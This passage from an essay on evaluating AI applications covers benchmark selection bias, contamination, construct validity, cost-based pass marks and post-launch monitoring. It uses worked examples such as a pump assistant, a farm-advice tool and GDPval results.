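Harder questions can separate the systems again, but the way a team finds them can bias the comparison. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* notes that the tasks in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinicians' questions, were ones that OpenAI's own models did poorly on. This puts those models at a disadvantage against competitors, whose weaknesses didn't affect which tasks were chosen. Experts could choose the hard questions instead, or the team could look for failures in systems that it doesn't plan to compare.

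Testing rare cases separately can also reveal differences that a random sample would miss. Suppose questions about pesticide poisoning make up 2% of traffic, and one application gets 90% of them right while another gets 60%. On a random sample of farmers' questions, this adds only 0.6 points to the difference between their scores, which is too small to detect with 114 questions. The 30-point gap would be obvious on a separate set of 100 poisoning questions.

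The team can also count serious errors. If it finds none in *n* randomly chosen answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. For 114 answers, that limit is about 2.6%, which would still allow up to about 26 serious errors a week at 1,000 questions a week.

### High scores on familiar questions

High scores can also come from familiarity with the test. OpenAI's GDPval has a public set of 220 professional tasks, and models may have seen those tasks or similar ones in training. Mercor tested models on 213 of them and on 132 new tasks that its own experts wrote in the same style. These five models did best on the new tasks:

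| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 |

The drop could come from contamination or from overfitting, which happens when developers repeatedly choose whatever raises the score on a familiar test. But the new tasks may also be harder, or their marking stricter. Mercor's additions to another public benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, suggest that difficulty varies between original and added questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 52% on the original questions and 61% on Mercor's, a difference that contamination of the original questions would not explain.

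The drop differs between models, so it can't be explained entirely by a difference in difficulty that lowers every score by the same number of points. This doesn't prove contamination, because harder tasks often widen the gaps between models' scores, and 132 tasks leave considerable sampling error. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. On the same page, it advertises more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for training models, and a developer that bought them might do better on new tasks in Mercor's style.

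Two checks would help separate these explanations. Professionals could do a sample of tasks from both sets to show whether people also find the new ones harder. Mercor could test models that developers finished training before OpenAI published the public tasks. Those models can't have seen the public tasks, so any drop in their scores on the new ones would have to come from difficulty or marking.

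A team can overfit its own private test even if no questions leak. Suppose it tries 20 equally good sets of instructions on the same 114 questions, and the results of any two sets differ on 8% of the questions. By luck alone, the best set will score about 3.5 points above the average. This is another reason to take the final score from held-back questions and to use them as rarely as possible. If the team publishes any questions, it can add a canary string, which is distinctive text that helps developers find the test in training data and remove it.

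### Does the test measure the work?

A precise score on fresh questions is of little use if the questions measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures what the test's makers say it measures. For example, a set of pump questions written in engineers' terms may be a poor measure of how well the assistant helps trainees.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

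The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52). The review also ends in 2024 and omits tests that companies published outside conferences, such as HealthBench. But errors of a few points wouldn't change the finding that most papers ranked models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance.

The review gives AIME as an example of an exam that works for students but leaves out something that matters for models. Students take AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

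Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability being tested precisely, testing its parts separately and analysing the errors. If the pump assistant mostly fails because it misreads a table format that no trainee would use, a low score is weak evidence of how good its advice is.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing benchmark scores with results in actual use. About 31% of the reviewed papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but this is less direct than following real users. The farm-advice initiative came closer to that by surveying farmers.

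The pump team could also record how often supervisors overrule the assistant on each topic. If they overrule it most on the topics where it scored worst, the test is measuring something that matters at work. To check whether a higher-scoring version is better, the team could assign shifts at random to the old or new version and compare how often supervisors overrule each. If the team replaced one version with the other, any change might come from new trainees or a different season.

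### Setting a pass mark

People often pick a pass mark such as 80% because it is a round number, but the right level depends on what errors cost. Suppose a good answer is worth *b* and a bad one costs *c*, compared with having no assistant. The assistant is worth using if its share of good answers *p* satisfies:

$$p \times b > (1-p) \times c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a bad answer does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the pass mark is 80%, and if it does 99 times as much, the pass mark is 99%. Both harm and benefit have to be measured against what people would do without the application. A trainee who would have asked an experienced colleague gains less from a good answer than one who would have guessed.

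The score should clear the pass mark by enough to allow for sampling error. On 114 questions, an application needs 100 correct answers, or 88%, before the bottom of its Wilson interval reaches 80%. An application with a true rate of 85% would score that high only about one time in four, so a strict rule on a small test will reject many applications that are good enough. The marker's strictness also affects the outcome. In the clinical exams of Britain's MRCP, a qualification for physicians, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail decision in 25, according to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026).

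A single pass mark isn't enough if some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a good answer from the pump assistant saves $10 of an operator's time, an ordinary mistake wastes $50, and an accident costs $100,000. If 90% of answers are good and 10% contain ordinary mistakes, the average answer is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = $4. If one answer in 25,000 caused an accident, that would cancel out the gain. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the team would need about 75,000 answers in a row with none that would cause an accident.

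No team will mark that many answers, but a team can reduce the harm a mistake does. If a supervisor has to approve any work on a pump and stops 99% of dangerous advice, the expected cost of a dangerous answer falls to $1,000. The assistant then has a net benefit as long as fewer than one in 250 answers is dangerous, and about 750 marked answers with no dangerous ones would be enough evidence of that. The team also has to test the 99% figure, because supervisors may check less carefully after months of seeing the assistant be right. A plant may refuse to accept injuries in exchange for any amount of saved time, and set a separate limit on dangerous advice.

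### After the launch

A passing score applies only to the version tested and to questions like those in the test. If the supplier updates the model or someone replaces a manual in the document store, the team needs to run the test again. Users who got good advice about pumps may also start asking about things nobody expected, such as the plant's compressors.

An operator could mark 100 randomly chosen live answers each month. If 85% were correct, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, no better than the original test's, but the questions would be ones trainees really asked. The sample would rarely include a dangerous answer, so supervisors should also report every one they see.
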